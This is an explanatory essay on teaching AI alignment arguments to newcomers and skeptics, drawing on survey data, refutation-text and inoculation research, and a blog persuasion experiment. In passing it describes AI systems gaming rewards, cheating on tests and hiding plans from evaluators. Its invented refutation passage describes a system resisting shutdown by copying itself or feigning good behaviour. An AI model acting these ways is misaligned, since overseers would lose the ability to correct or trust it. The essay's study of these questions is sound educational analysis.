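# Teaching AI Alignment Arguments to Newcomers and Skeptics: What the Evidence Shows

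## What newcomers are taught, what they already believe and how success is measured

AI alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Some researchers argue that alignment is hard, and that failure in a very capable system could lead to human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. Dangers of this size are usually called existential risks. For more than a decade, people convinced by these arguments have tried to explain them to others through essays, videos, courses, forums, chatbots, talks and debates.

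Naive newcomers have not encountered the alignment arguments and have no settled view of them. Skeptical newcomers have encountered some version and reject it, and they may well be experts in another part of AI. General unease about AI is common. In June 2026, Pew Research Center found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. However, few studies have examined whether these people could state the alignment arguments.

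### The arguments as conditional steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) presents a leading version of the argument. It considers systems that outperform the best humans at powerful tasks such as research and strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand how power over people would affect those plans. The argument has six premises: such systems become feasible, people have strong incentives to build them, safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive, some of the unsafe ones seek power, their power-seeking grows until humanity has lost control, and that loss is a catastrophe. Each premise assumes the ones before it, so the probabilities multiply. Giving every premise an 80% chance yields an overall probability of about 26%. Carlsmith's own estimate in 2021 was about 5% by 2070, which rose to above 10% a year later.

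Most teaching concentrates on the middle of this chain, which starts with training. To build a modern system, developers take a more or less random network and repeatedly adjust it toward behavior that scores well, so nobody directly installs a goal or fully understands the resulting mechanism. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* lists this as the "powerful black boxes" argument. The score can also fail to capture what the developers wanted. One agent, rewarded for minimizing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering.

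The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, recounts the tomato case and doubts that it applies to very capable systems, because language models already grasp ordinary moral limits. Thorstad gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible reasons. This shows the kind of answer the model can give, which may differ from what training made it pursue. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tests this more directly. The researchers trained copies of a model on invented documents about what its grader and some other party preferred, then observed whose preferences the copies followed. Versions of OpenAI's o3 from a run without safety training often followed the grader over users or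 developers.

Even a well-chosen reward can leave a system with a goal nobody intended. One agent that learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews published threat models, several of which trace misaligned goals to current training methods. Thorstad objects that misalignment can be too slight to fear, as in a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea. Many of the known examples also involve very simple systems, and broader training should reduce the errors. However, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives mathematical conditions under which virtually any objective defined by outcomes leads to catastrophe once the agent is capable enough. It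 is unclear how well real systems fit such conditions. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), which ties the whole argument for misalignment risk to current training techniques, acknowledges that many of its concepts remain abstract and informal.

The next argument is instrumental convergence, the claim that systems with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and staying switched on. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) explains that self-preservation helps with virtually any goal because a system that no longer exists cannot achieve anything. Thorstad's main criticism is that catastrophe follows only if many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. That is a much stronger claim than that they would pursue power at all, which is itself stronger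 than the claim that power would help them. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, since fairness and other people's welfare count too. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, formalized the idea and found that it contains some truth but may predict little, because one cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its final goals. It predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

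Finally, people may fail to notice the problem or to correct it. Even current systems are hard to interpret, and a system with a goal its makers would reject has a reason to hide that goal and resist a shutdown. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites growing experimental evidence of models that can tell tests from real use, or that cheat on tests and learn to disguise their plans. It also says the evidence is insufficient to determine reliably whether and how these behaviors would scale to a loss of control. Skeptics expect many chances to intervene. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) analyzes a case from the Lex Fridman podcast in which the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that development will be gradual and that countermeasures will keep pace. Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, argued on the same podcast that existential risks allow no second chance.

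### What newcomers already believe

When asked what technology AI first brings to mind, Americans now name chatbots most often, though no single answer dominates. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,119 adults and found that about three in ten named chatbots, while 8% named robots or science fiction. Nearly half had heard or read a lot about AI, up from 26% in 2022.

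People's ideas about how AI works are much less accurate. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) draws on an August 2025 poll of 2,301 American adults. Only 39% correctly answered that AI systems learn to write by reading huge amounts of text, while 33% thought that programmers had written down the rules. About 45% believed that a chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database, and regular users did no better than others. This is a problem for anyone teaching alignment, because a listener who pictures hand-written rules will probably take "unintended goal" to mean "bug" and wonder why nobody just fixes it.

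A Carnegie Mellon University survey had similar results. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 960 American participants one of 24 scenarios about a fictional chatbot called Waso, covering 12 kinds of failure. Half the versions described only the task, such as finding a nut-free recipe for a friend with an allergy, and asked what could go wrong. Participants mostly named faults they could see on the screen. Of these answers, 27.8% mentioned poor or unsatisfactory output and 26.7% mentioned made-up information. Participants rarely mentioned earlier causes, such as how developers collect data or whether they disclose a system's limits. They also rarely mentioned malicious use, but the scenarios mostly cast them as the users, which may have kept them from imagining users doing harm.

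In the sample, 85% had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of American adults in a Pew survey that Li and colleagues cite, so inexperience is unlikely to explain the gaps. But the survey measured awareness of 12 ordinary failures, none of which concerns a system's goals, so it doesn't show what people would make of a system that pursues the wrong goal very competently. The results do suggest that people who know AI by its mistakes may well take "misaligned" to mean "unreliable". *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, by contrast, attributes the danger to extraordinary competence.

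There is more direct evidence about skeptical newcomers. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Researchers asked 1,101 Americans recruited online whether they agreed with it, then sorted the written reasons of the 342 who disagreed into themes. An answer could have more than one theme. The right-hand column below compares each theme with the steps above, and was not part of the researchers' analysis.

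| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 | How it bears on the arguments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other problems deserve priority | 36% | Compatible with accepting every step |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | Rejects the conclusion without saying which step fails |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | A dispute about timing, or a belief that the claim concerns today's systems |
| People will control AI | 8.8% | A dispute about correction, or a belief that AI only does what programmers wrote |
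| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | Compatible with most steps |
| AI is not capable of it, often because it lacks feelings | 5.0% | Often a misreading, since no step needs feelings |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% | Names no step |

Only two people objected that AI has no body. The large share for other priorities is partly due to the wording, which invites a comparison with nuclear war, and the reasons people gave may be rationalizations. Still, the table suggests that a teacher who spends an hour on killer robots would not address most of these people's objections.

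### Misreading and disagreement

A misreading is a mistake about what an argument claims. For example, people who object that an AI "would have to hate us" have misread the arguments, which require only a capable system whose goals give human interests too little weight. Someone who says "such systems are far off" is disagreeing with the premise that they will soon be feasible, and may understand everything else. A teacher can correct a misreading with, for instance, a refutation text, which states a misconception, identifies it as wrong and explains the correct account. Using a refutation text on a disagreement would treat a person's forecast as a mistake.

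Even experts can confuse misconceptions with disagreements. Respondents to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) named opposing views as the top misconception about catastrophic AI risk. Writers on both sides also use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably, as Swoboda and colleagues point out, so some misreadings come from the texts themselves. Some objections are neither misconceptions nor disagreements with a step in the argument. For example, the charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is about the effects of such talk, and could be right even if every step in the argument for extinction risk were correct.

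Koçak and colleagues give some idea of how informed people disagree about existential risk. They used a group of language models to break podcast guests' opinions into premises, then compared optimists with pessimists. Of the root points of conflict, 40.1% concerned causes and 25.7% concerned forecasts. Current facts made up 19.0% and values 11.1%, both less than their share of the premises. The guests were mostly experts or close to it, and a transcript may not reveal a speaker's real reasons. Even so, a skeptic who says "I think capability will arrive slowly enough for us to react" is raising a point on which informed people disagree.

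### Five outcomes, and a short test

A lesson can change a person's understanding, belief, concern, confidence and actions, and a change in one need not bring a change in the others. Understanding here means being able to state an argument's premises, what it does not claim and its main objections, whether or not one accepts it. Belief is how likely a person thinks the predicted outcome is, often given as p(doom), a stated probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI. Concern is how much that outcome troubles them, and someone who puts its probability at 2% may worry more than someone who puts it at 30%. Confidence is how sure they are of their view, and action is what they then do, such as taking a course or writing to a legislator.

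Surveys tend to measure some outcomes but leave out understanding. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), from a book talk at Harvard, separates perceived risk, confidence and priority, which is more than most surveys do. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, included a scored test with 16 items on what AI can currently do. Among high scorers, 79% called possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, against 48% of low scorers. But the test covered capabilities rather than arguments, and some items, such as whether AI can already deceive people or act to avoid a shutdown, gave credit for an answer that a worried person would tend to pick anyway. The gap therefore doesn't show that people who understand the arguments worry more.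 People who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert tended to share the views of the low scorers, so self-rated knowledge is a poor substitute for a test.

A usable test can be very short. Here is an invented one, with true-or-false items about what the alignment arguments claim:

1. The arguments depend on an AI system being conscious or hating people. (False)
2. According to the arguments, a system can score well in training and still have a goal its developers did not intend. (True)
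3. According to the arguments, every AI system will try to seize power. (False)
4. According to the arguments, a system with a harmless-sounding goal could have a reason to avoid being switched off. (True)
5. A critic can accept that power is useful for most goals and still deny that AI systems would seize it. (True)

One further question asks how concerned the reader is about losing control of advanced AI, from "not at all" to "very". A convinced skeptic can get all five items right. With a pass mark of four, someone who flips a coin for each item passes about 19% of the time, so the test suits groups better than individuals. Together the score and the concern question give four types of reader:

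| | Concerned | Not concerned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Passes the test** | Follows the arguments and finds them worrying | Follows the arguments and rejects a premise, or has other priorities |
| **Fails the test** | Frightened, perhaps by a story about hateful machines | Dismissive, perhaps of the same story |

Teaching succeeded with both readers in the top row, but a rise in p(doom) can't identify them. Suppose three classes of 100 people each start with an average p(doom) of 10%, and nobody can yet pass the test. In the first class, 50 people learn the arguments and move to 30%, which raises the class average to 20%. In the second, 50 people come to believe that chatbots secretly hate them and also move to 30%, so the average is again 20%. In the third, all 100 people learn the arguments, but half rise to 15% and half fall to 5%, so the average stays at 10% even though this lesson taught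 the most people.

### How studies detect a change

The simplest way to look for an effect is a pre/post design, in which the same people answer the same questions before and after a lesson. The Harvard survey used this design, which can measure change but can't establish its cause. People may have read the news in between, or the first questions may have prompted them to think harder. Those who complete the second survey may also differ from those who dropped out.

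A control group deals with much of this. Comparable people, ideally assigned at random, get no lesson or an irrelevant one and answer the same questions. If the share passing the test rises from 40% to 65% among those taught and from 40% to 50% among the controls, the lesson accounts for 15 percentage points of the gain. Without the controls, a researcher would attribute all 25 to the lesson.

Demand effects, where people give the answers they think the questioner wants, are harder to remove. After an hour-long talk on extinction, those answers are easy to guess. Self-reported concern and p(doom) are the most vulnerable, since anyone can tick a higher number. A test of understanding is safer, provided that the alarming answer is sometimes wrong, as it is for the item on whether every AI system will try to seize power. It also helps to ask again some weeks later, in a setting with no visible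 link to the lesson, which also shows whether any changes lasted.

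## How research on science teaching corrects misconceptions

People explaining the alignment arguments often respond to a skeptic's doubts with more information. This approach assumes that people reject a scientific claim because they lack facts, and will accept it once they have them. Science communication researchers call this assumption the deficit model. Simis, Madden and colleagues (2016) suggest in *The lure of rationality* that the model persists partly because scientists' training leads them to expect audiences to process information rationally.

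The model fails when the objection isn't about facts. *Insanity is doing the same thing over and over again* (2026), a commentary on science communication, argues that skepticism toward science often comes from values and worldviews, and that more evidence doesn't help when it does. For example, a lecture on how training works would not answer people who reject the one-sentence statement on extinction because they think other problems deserve priority. The model also fits badly when the skeptic is an expert who knows more about neural networks than the teacher.

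Newcomers also arrive with their own ideas. Someone who thinks programmers wrote a chatbot's rules can hear an accurate lecture on training and take it as a description of how the programmers wrote those rules.

Still, information can be useful. Besley and Yeo, in *The Evidence Against the Deficit Model May Not Be What You Think* (2026), note that the evidence shows only a weak link between one kind of textbook knowledge and favorable attitudes to science. They cite substantial evidence that even one-way communication can change beliefs and feelings if it is well designed. The useful question for a teacher is therefore which information to give and in what form.

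### How a refutation text works

The refutation text is one form with good evidence behind it. *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning* (Schroeder and Kucera, 2022) gives an example about the peregrine falcon, which many people believe is on the US list of endangered and threatened species. The refutation text states this belief, says it is untrue, and adds that the last subspecies was removed from the list in 1999. An ordinary expository text would mention only the removal.

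The Knowledge Revision Components framework, a theory by the psychologist Panayiota Kendeou and colleagues, offers one explanation of why it helps to mention a misconception when correcting it. The theory assumes that people never erase an old idea from long-term memory, so a new idea has to compete with it. For example, if someone who believes that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database reads only that it generates text from patterns it learned in training, the database may never come to mind. They then have both ideas in memory, and the next conversation about chatbots may well bring back the old one.

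A refutation text begins by stating the misconception, which brings it into the reader's working memory. The reader then learns that it is wrong and reads the correct explanation while the misconception is still active. With both ideas in mind at once, the reader can notice the conflict and connect the new account to the old one. Later, a cue that used to activate only the misconception can activate both ideas, and the explanation makes the reader more likely to use the new one. Derek Muller's physics videos use the same approach.

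Schroeder and Kucera pooled 44 comparisons from 33 studies, with 3,869 participants. Readers of refutation texts scored 0.41 standard deviations higher on later tests than comparison groups (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.51). If scores follow a bell curve, the average reader of a refutation text outscored about 66% of the comparison group. This is a respectable result because the comparison groups usually read a text too, most often an expository one.

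The true advantage may be smaller, because journals tend to prefer positive results. When Schroeder and Kucera used a standard method to adjust for missing studies, the effect fell to 0.28. The six comparisons from theses and dissertations averaged only 0.11, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

A larger meta-analysis eases some of this worry. In *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions*, Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues (2024) combined 76 studies with 10,265 participants and searched hard for unpublished work. Refutation texts increased accurate beliefs by 0.37 standard deviations and reduced inaccurate ones by 0.38. The advantage was somewhat smaller in unpublished studies than in published ones, but the difference was not significant.

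Danielson and colleagues tested 26 features of the texts, readers and studies, and none explained why some effects were larger than others. They suggest that the advantage may be modest but stable. Its stability is open to doubt, because their 95% prediction interval for accurate beliefs, which estimates where the effect in a new study would fall, runs from -0.53 to 1.26. A teacher who writes a single refutation text therefore can't count on getting the average effect.

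Beliefs changed more than attitudes did. Seven studies measured attitudes, and the average change was 0.08, again indistinguishable from zero. If seven studies can be trusted, this suggests that people can learn what a text says without adopting the writer's feelings about it. That is good news for anyone who wants newcomers to state the arguments correctly, though it would disappoint someone who wants to raise alarm about AI.

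The few comparisons in Schroeder and Kucera's analysis that tested people more than a month later still found an advantage, but it is less clear that readers can use what they have learned in a new setting. *Knowledge transfer in the context of refutation texts* reports three experiments in which readers applied their corrected knowledge to a new text only when it followed soon after the refutation. A newcomer may therefore pass a test soon after a lesson but fall back on the old idea when reading a news story about AI months later.

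### Does repeating a mistake make it stronger?

For years, teachers had a reason to avoid refuting misconceptions. In 2010, the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that such weapons had been found. If this "backfire effect" were common, correcting a skeptic would often be worse than saying nothing.

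Later studies have mostly failed to find the backfire effect. *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2016) reports five experiments with more than 10,100 people and 52 issues, chosen from the polarized subjects on which backfire seemed most likely. No correction backfired. *Backfire effects after correcting misinformation are strongly associated with reliability* (Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues, 2021) reports that apparent backfire was more common on survey questions that people answered less consistently when asked twice, so some of the original effect was probably noise.

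A second version of the worry is that repeating a myth makes it familiar, and people then mistake familiarity for truth. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* traces the only clear demonstration to an unpublished study of a flyer that set myths about the flu vaccine beside facts. Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, tried and failed to reproduce a later result of this kind. Repeating a false claim without a correction does make it more believable. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, calls backfire "fairly rare" and advises writers to state the falsehood briefly and give the correction more prominence.

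People who believed a false claim and then read a correction usually still believe it more than people who never encountered it. Researchers disagree about how to describe this evidence, since one can measure how far a correction lowers belief or how much of the false claim's influence remains. *Reply to corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2026) defends an earlier meta-analysis on this point, arguing that the original team kept the two effects separate in its data and that combining different measures is the essence of meta-analysis. Both descriptions can be true of the same experiment. If belief in a myth rises from 20% to 60% and a correction brings it down to 35%, the correction has lowered belief by 25 percentage points, but belief is still 15 points higher than before people encountered the myth.

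### Warning people in advance

Because misconceptions are so hard to remove completely, some psychologists try to prevent them. Their approach, called inoculation, warns people that they may encounter a misleading claim and refutes it in advance. It is named after vaccination because people encounter a weak form of the claim before the strong one. Some interventions target a single claim, while others teach people to recognize a general manipulation technique, such as a false dilemma, often through a short video or a game.

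The effects last at least a week, according to van der Linden and colleagues, and up to three months or more with reminders. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that games and videos made people better at telling reliable from unreliable content without making them more suspicious overall. This addresses critics' worry that inoculation simply makes people distrust everything. The method separates the ability to discriminate from a general tendency to say "unreliable". A person with only that tendency might reject all twenty headlines in a set of ten reliable and ten unreliable ones, catching every false story but learning nothing about telling them apart.

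The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, describes this as a direct rebuttal to an earlier reanalysis of only eight studies. The rebuttal is strong evidence about judging news, though van der Linden and Stephan Lewandowsky, two of its authors, have developed and tested many inoculation interventions. Judging a headline is also a much smaller task than following an argument with six premises.

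In a lesson on alignment, a teacher might say, "You will probably hear that people worried about AI expect it to become conscious and turn on us. Their arguments don't depend on consciousness, because a system can pursue a goal without feeling anything." The same method can protect people from bad arguments for worry. A teacher could warn that alarming screenshots of chatbots will circulate, and explain that a threat written at a user's request is weak evidence of what a system would do.

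But the technique works on any claim the teacher calls misleading. A teacher could inoculate newcomers against the view that AI will develop gradually enough for people to fix its failures, a serious position held by informed skeptics. This would make newcomers worse at weighing an objection they ought to consider. Simchon and colleagues' approach suggests checking for this by giving people a mix of sound and unsound arguments from both sides and seeing whether the lesson helps them tell good arguments from bad or only makes them reject one side.

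### Tools, people and film villains

Some misconceptions survive refutation because they are part of a larger set of beliefs. The psychologist Michelene Chi argues that the most stubborn ones put a thing in the wrong category. Calling a whale a fish is a mistake of this kind, but it is easy to fix because, as Chi explains in *Learning About Emergence and Heat Transfer*, most students already know what a mammal is and can reclassify the whale as one.

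The trouble starts when the learner doesn't have the right category. Chi's *Commonsense Conceptions of Emergent Processes* contrasts blood circulating through the body with dye spreading through water. Circulation is a direct process, in which the heart pushes the blood along. The dye also seems to flow, but its spread is the overall result of molecules moving at random, with nothing pushing it toward the clear water. Students who know only direct processes look for whatever is doing the pushing. An essay on the science-teaching site SERC (2010) reports similar trouble with electric current, which novices didn't describe as an emergent process because they had no such category.

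Chi's examples come from physics and biology, but the account extends to AI. Many newcomers think of AI as a tool, and they assume that a tool is broken if it does something its user didn't intend. So it makes no sense to them that a system could be extremely good at doing the wrong thing.

Others think of AI as a person. They expect danger to come from feelings and motives, so they reasonably ask why an AI would hate anyone, or conclude that it can't be dangerous because it has no emotions. Correcting only the claim about hatred may achieve little, because someone who learns that an AI could do harm without hatred, but still pictures a person, will look for another human motive such as ambition or resentment.

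People who picture AI as a film villain imagine it as a person and also give it a story, in which the machine wakes up, decides to rebel and then goes to war. *Addressing robust misconceptions through the ontological distinction between sequential and emergent processes* proposes that familiarity with storytelling gives people a story-like template for processes, which they apply more readily than the idea of emergence. Training a neural network fits this template poorly, because any goal the network ends up with may form gradually, without anyone having chosen it.

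Such a newcomer lacks a category for systems that act toward an outcome because a selection process shaped them to. Natural selection offers a familiar starting point, since a plant grows toward light even though it wants nothing and nobody designed it. The comparison is limited because the arguments concern systems that can plan, which plants can't do.

Teachers also have reason to be careful about calling it "wrong" to see AI as a tool. Some experts believe AI will remain a tool in the sense that people will direct it throughout, so a teacher who says that AI is not a tool is taking a side. It is safer to say that the arguments concern systems that make and carry out plans, and to let people judge for themselves whether such systems will exist.

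### Explaining a mechanism

People tend to think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. In *Climate Change Conceptual Change* (2016), Ranney and Clark invite readers to take no more than 40 seconds to explain how global warming works. They say that even some environmental scientists and climate communicators were distressed to find they couldn't. They also cite Philip Fernbach and colleagues, who found that asking people for a step-by-step explanation reduces the illusion.

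Ranney and Clark's first experiment showed that people can accept global warming without understanding how it works. They surveyed 270 people in San Diego, mostly visitors to parks. About 80% accepted that global warming was happening, but only 12% mentioned gases trapping heat. Nobody described the key step, which is that Earth absorbs visible sunlight and gives off infrared light, which greenhouse gases absorb on its way out. Many people worried about AI may likewise be convinced of a conclusion without being able to state the steps that lead to it.

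The researchers then wrote a 400-word explanation of the mechanism. In their second experiment, 126 students in California and Texas read it. The share who correctly described the difference between light arriving and light leaving rose from 20% to 56%, and the share who explained how greenhouse gases interact with that light rose from 27% to 63%. In two further experiments, one with 80 students and one with 38 workers recruited online, the researchers tested people again several days later.

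| Average score | Before | Just after | About 4 to 6 days later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students' knowledge (0–9) | 3.8 | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| Online workers' knowledge (0–9) | 1.9 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Students' acceptance of global warming (1–9) | 6.20 | 6.54 | 6.44 |
| Online workers' acceptance of global warming (1–9) | 6.3 | 6.6 | 6.6 |

Knowledge rose by about 30% of its scale and acceptance by about 4%. Ranney and Clark emphasize that acceptance rose at all, since some researchers had argued that people's political culture would prevent it. Among the online workers, conservatives gained about as much as liberals, though a difference could easily go undetected in a group of 38. The gap between the two measures is more interesting for teaching alignment, because it suggests that a few minutes of reading can change what people can explain while barely changing what they believe. A study that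 measured only belief would have missed most of the learning.

In a fifth experiment, 63 high-school students had three 15-minute lessons on the mechanism. One group also estimated six statistics about climate change and then learned the true values, while the other did this with unrelated statistics. Both groups improved. After 34 days, the group given climate statistics had kept a gain of 0.8 points on a four-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the other group. A few surprising and relevant facts therefore seem to help students remember an explanation.

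These studies are small, and most compare the same people before and after. Everyone in the second to fifth experiments received an explanation of the mechanism, so no comparison group received an irrelevant text. A separate team also tested explanations of the mechanism in *Addressing Global Warming Denialism* (Rotman, Weber and Perkins, 2020). In their university's summary, *Knowledge of greenhouse gas effect shifts public opinion on global warming* (WSU), Perkins says that a significant portion of participants changed their attitudes.

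Ranney and Clark's last two experiments presented statistics without explaining the mechanism of global warming. In one, 38 online workers saw seven representative statistics, and their acceptance of global warming rose from 6.4 to 6.8. In the other, 104 students saw cherry-picked statistics of the kind that climate skeptics circulate, and their acceptance fell. Well-chosen statistics can evidently move people toward the truth or away from it, so a shift in belief after a lesson on AI is poor evidence that the lesson was accurate.

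An alignment teacher could use the 40-second exercise before a lesson. A dismissive newcomer tries to explain how operators would notice and stop a capable system that was hiding its aims. A frightened one tries to explain how a misaligned system running in a data center would cause a catastrophe. Each is likely to find a step missing from their explanation, and the lesson on the mechanism can start there.

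### A refutation of "we can always switch it off"

A person who raises this objection may mistakenly think that worried researchers have overlooked the off switch, or may know what those researchers say about it and still expect the switch to work. The invented passage below refutes only the mistaken belief about the researchers.

> **Misconception.** Many people think that researchers who worry about AI have forgotten the off switch, and that operators can simply turn off a system that does something harmful. **Refutation.** This misunderstands the researchers' argument, which covers the off switch directly. **Explanation.** Suppose a company asks a very capable system to run a two-year research program. A shutdown in the first month would leave the program unfinished, so a system that plans ahead has a reason to prevent one. It would have this reason even if it didn't fear death and nobody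 had programmed it to survive. It might copy itself to other computers, or behave well until its operators depend on it too much to turn it off. The switch protects people only if they notice the problem in time and can still use it. **Still disputed.** A system with a reason to prevent a shutdown won't necessarily try, or succeed if it does. Developers may find ways to train systems that accept being turned off. Some researchers expect AI to improve slowly enough for people to catch failures and fix them. Others think that the first serious failure could be impossible to reverse.

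A shorter version might read, "Many people think we can switch AI off. They are wrong, because it will stop us." This has the form of a refutation text, but it presents a contested prediction as fact and treats informed skeptics as confused. Anyone who later learned that experts disagree would have good reason to distrust the rest of the lesson.

The fourth part of the passage departs from the standard format, so the average effects from the meta-analyses may not apply to it. It also differs from an ordinary two-sided message, which presents objections to its own case, by marking where the correction ends and the disagreement begins. One could test the passage by asking readers why a system without feelings might avoid a shutdown, and asking again a month later with a different task in place of the research program. A reader who answers correctly but expects people to manage to turn the system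 off has still understood the passage.

### When experts disagree about the answer

None of these experiments concerned AI, and nearly all of them dealt with questions that have an established correct answer. The mechanism of global warming is settled science, so Ranney and Clark could reasonably treat greater acceptance as progress. The same applies to the studies on vaccines and to the chatbot dialogues that try to talk believers out of conspiracy theories. Danielson and colleagues found that refutation texts worked about as well on controversial topics as on others, but their controversial topics were evolution, climate change and vaccination, which divide the public far more than they divide scientists. Their result is weak evidence about how such texts would work on a subject that divides experts.

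In teaching alignment, answers about what a particular argument says can be marked right or wrong. For example, anyone can check the text of Carlsmith's version to see that it has six premises and that none mentions hatred. A teacher still has to name the version, because a claim that misreads one author may describe another quite well. But where the evidence doesn't settle whether a premise is true, a test that marked either answer wrong would measure agreement with whoever wrote the test.

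Research on refutation also deals mostly with single claims. Danielson and colleagues note that more deeply rooted concepts may need longer and more interactive teaching than one text can provide. A refutation text can probably correct the belief that programmers write a chatbot's rules, but it is much less likely to give someone a new category for trained systems and help them understand how six premises fit together.

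*Communicating scientific findings with the public* (Hunsberger, Geraci and Vaid, 2026) reports two experiments on health misconceptions that compared explanations using tentative phrases, such as "evidence suggests", with explanations using assertive ones, such as "this is proven". Both kinds corrected people's beliefs, but the assertive kind worked better. This gives teachers of a disputed subject an incentive to sound surer than they are. They can honestly be assertive about what the arguments claim, for example that no step requires the AI to be conscious, but they have to stay tentative about whether a capable system would resist a shutdown, even if readers remember that part less well.

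## Four introductory essays compared in an experiment on blog readers

In 2016, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, was planning a persuasive essay on AI risk and first wanted to know whether someone else had already written a better one. In *AI Persuasion Experiment*, Alexander (2016) asked the blog's readers to read one essay and answer some questions, and especially invited people who knew nothing about the subject or thought it was stupid. Unlike most research on refutation texts, this experiment dealt with a question on which experts disagree.

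Four of the essays made the case for worrying about AI. Tim Urban's *The AI Revolution*, from the blog Wait But Why, is informal and full of graphs. Alexander's own draft, *Superintelligence FAQ*, answers common questions one by one. Michael Cohen's *Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* uses jokes and pictures. Lyle Cantor's *Russell, Bostrom, and the Risk of AI* is more academic and, by Cantor's estimate, about a fifth as long as the others. A control group read an essay by the physicist Sean Carroll on whether we live in a simulation.

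The last digit of readers' birth dates determined which essay they got, which is nearly as good as random assignment. Alexander removed the authors' names, and only about 10% of readers were fairly sure who had written theirs. About half of the participants, chosen by surname, answered the questions both before and after reading. The main outcome, chosen in advance, was how concerned people were about AI risk overall, on a scale from 1 to 10.

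### A small rise that mostly lasted

Alexander reports in *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* that concern rose by an average of 0.5 points, and that all five groups averaged between 5 and 6 after reading. Readers of the AI essays were significantly more concerned than the control group, but the four essays didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives little sign that the long essays worked better than Cantor's short one.

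The half-point change is the difference between answers before and after reading, so it may overstate the essays' effect. A commenter called PedroS used the published data to calculate the share of people each essay persuaded. PedroS didn't define "persuaded", but presumably meant that people gave a higher rating afterward. If so, 62% to 64% of those who read an AI essay became more concerned, but so did 50% of the control group, who read no argument about AI risk. Only the difference of about 13 percentage points is evidence that the essays worked.

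Carroll's essay wasn't a neutral comparison either. One reader said it had greatly lowered their estimate of AI risk, and another took from it a new argument that humans may be unable to simulate human-level intelligence. If many people reacted this way, the gap between the groups overstates how persuasive the AI essays were.

A month later, Alexander invited the same people back to answer questions without reading anything (*AI Persuasion Followup Survey*, 2016). Concern had fallen by about 0.2 points since they read the essays, which left roughly two-thirds of the effect. Every group that had read an AI essay was still significantly more concerned than the control group. Concern had fallen most among Cantor's readers, which Alexander attributed to noise.

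Research on newspaper opinion pieces makes this persistence believable. *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) randomly assigned about 3,570 online workers to read one of five op-eds or nothing. The op-eds moved opinions on their subjects by about 0.5 points on a seven-point scale, a somewhat larger share of the scale than in Alexander's experiment. According to the World Economic Forum (2018), the gap between readers and the control group shrank by about half in the first ten days and then changed little up to day 30.

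Other effects fade faster. In an experiment described in *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, videos of uncivil political discussion lowered trust in politics, but the difference was no longer statistically significant about a month later.

### Which steps readers doubted

Participants also rated several steps of the argument from 1 (very unlikely) to 10 (very likely). A superintelligent AI here means one far more capable than any human.

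| Step | Average before | Average after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People invent human-level AI before 2100 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Human-level AI becomes superintelligent within 30 years | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Human-level AI becomes superintelligent within 1 year | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| A superintelligent AI becomes hostile to humanity or in conflict with its interests | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| A hostile superintelligence defeats humans | 6.8 | 7.1 |

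Every nonzero change was statistically significant. Readers most doubted that AI would go from human level to superintelligence within a year, and next most that human-level AI would arrive this century. Alexander found this encouraging, because the argument doesn't strictly need either step. For example, an AI that took 30 years to become superintelligent could still be dangerous. The survey took place six years before ChatGPT's release, so newcomers today may well doubt different steps.

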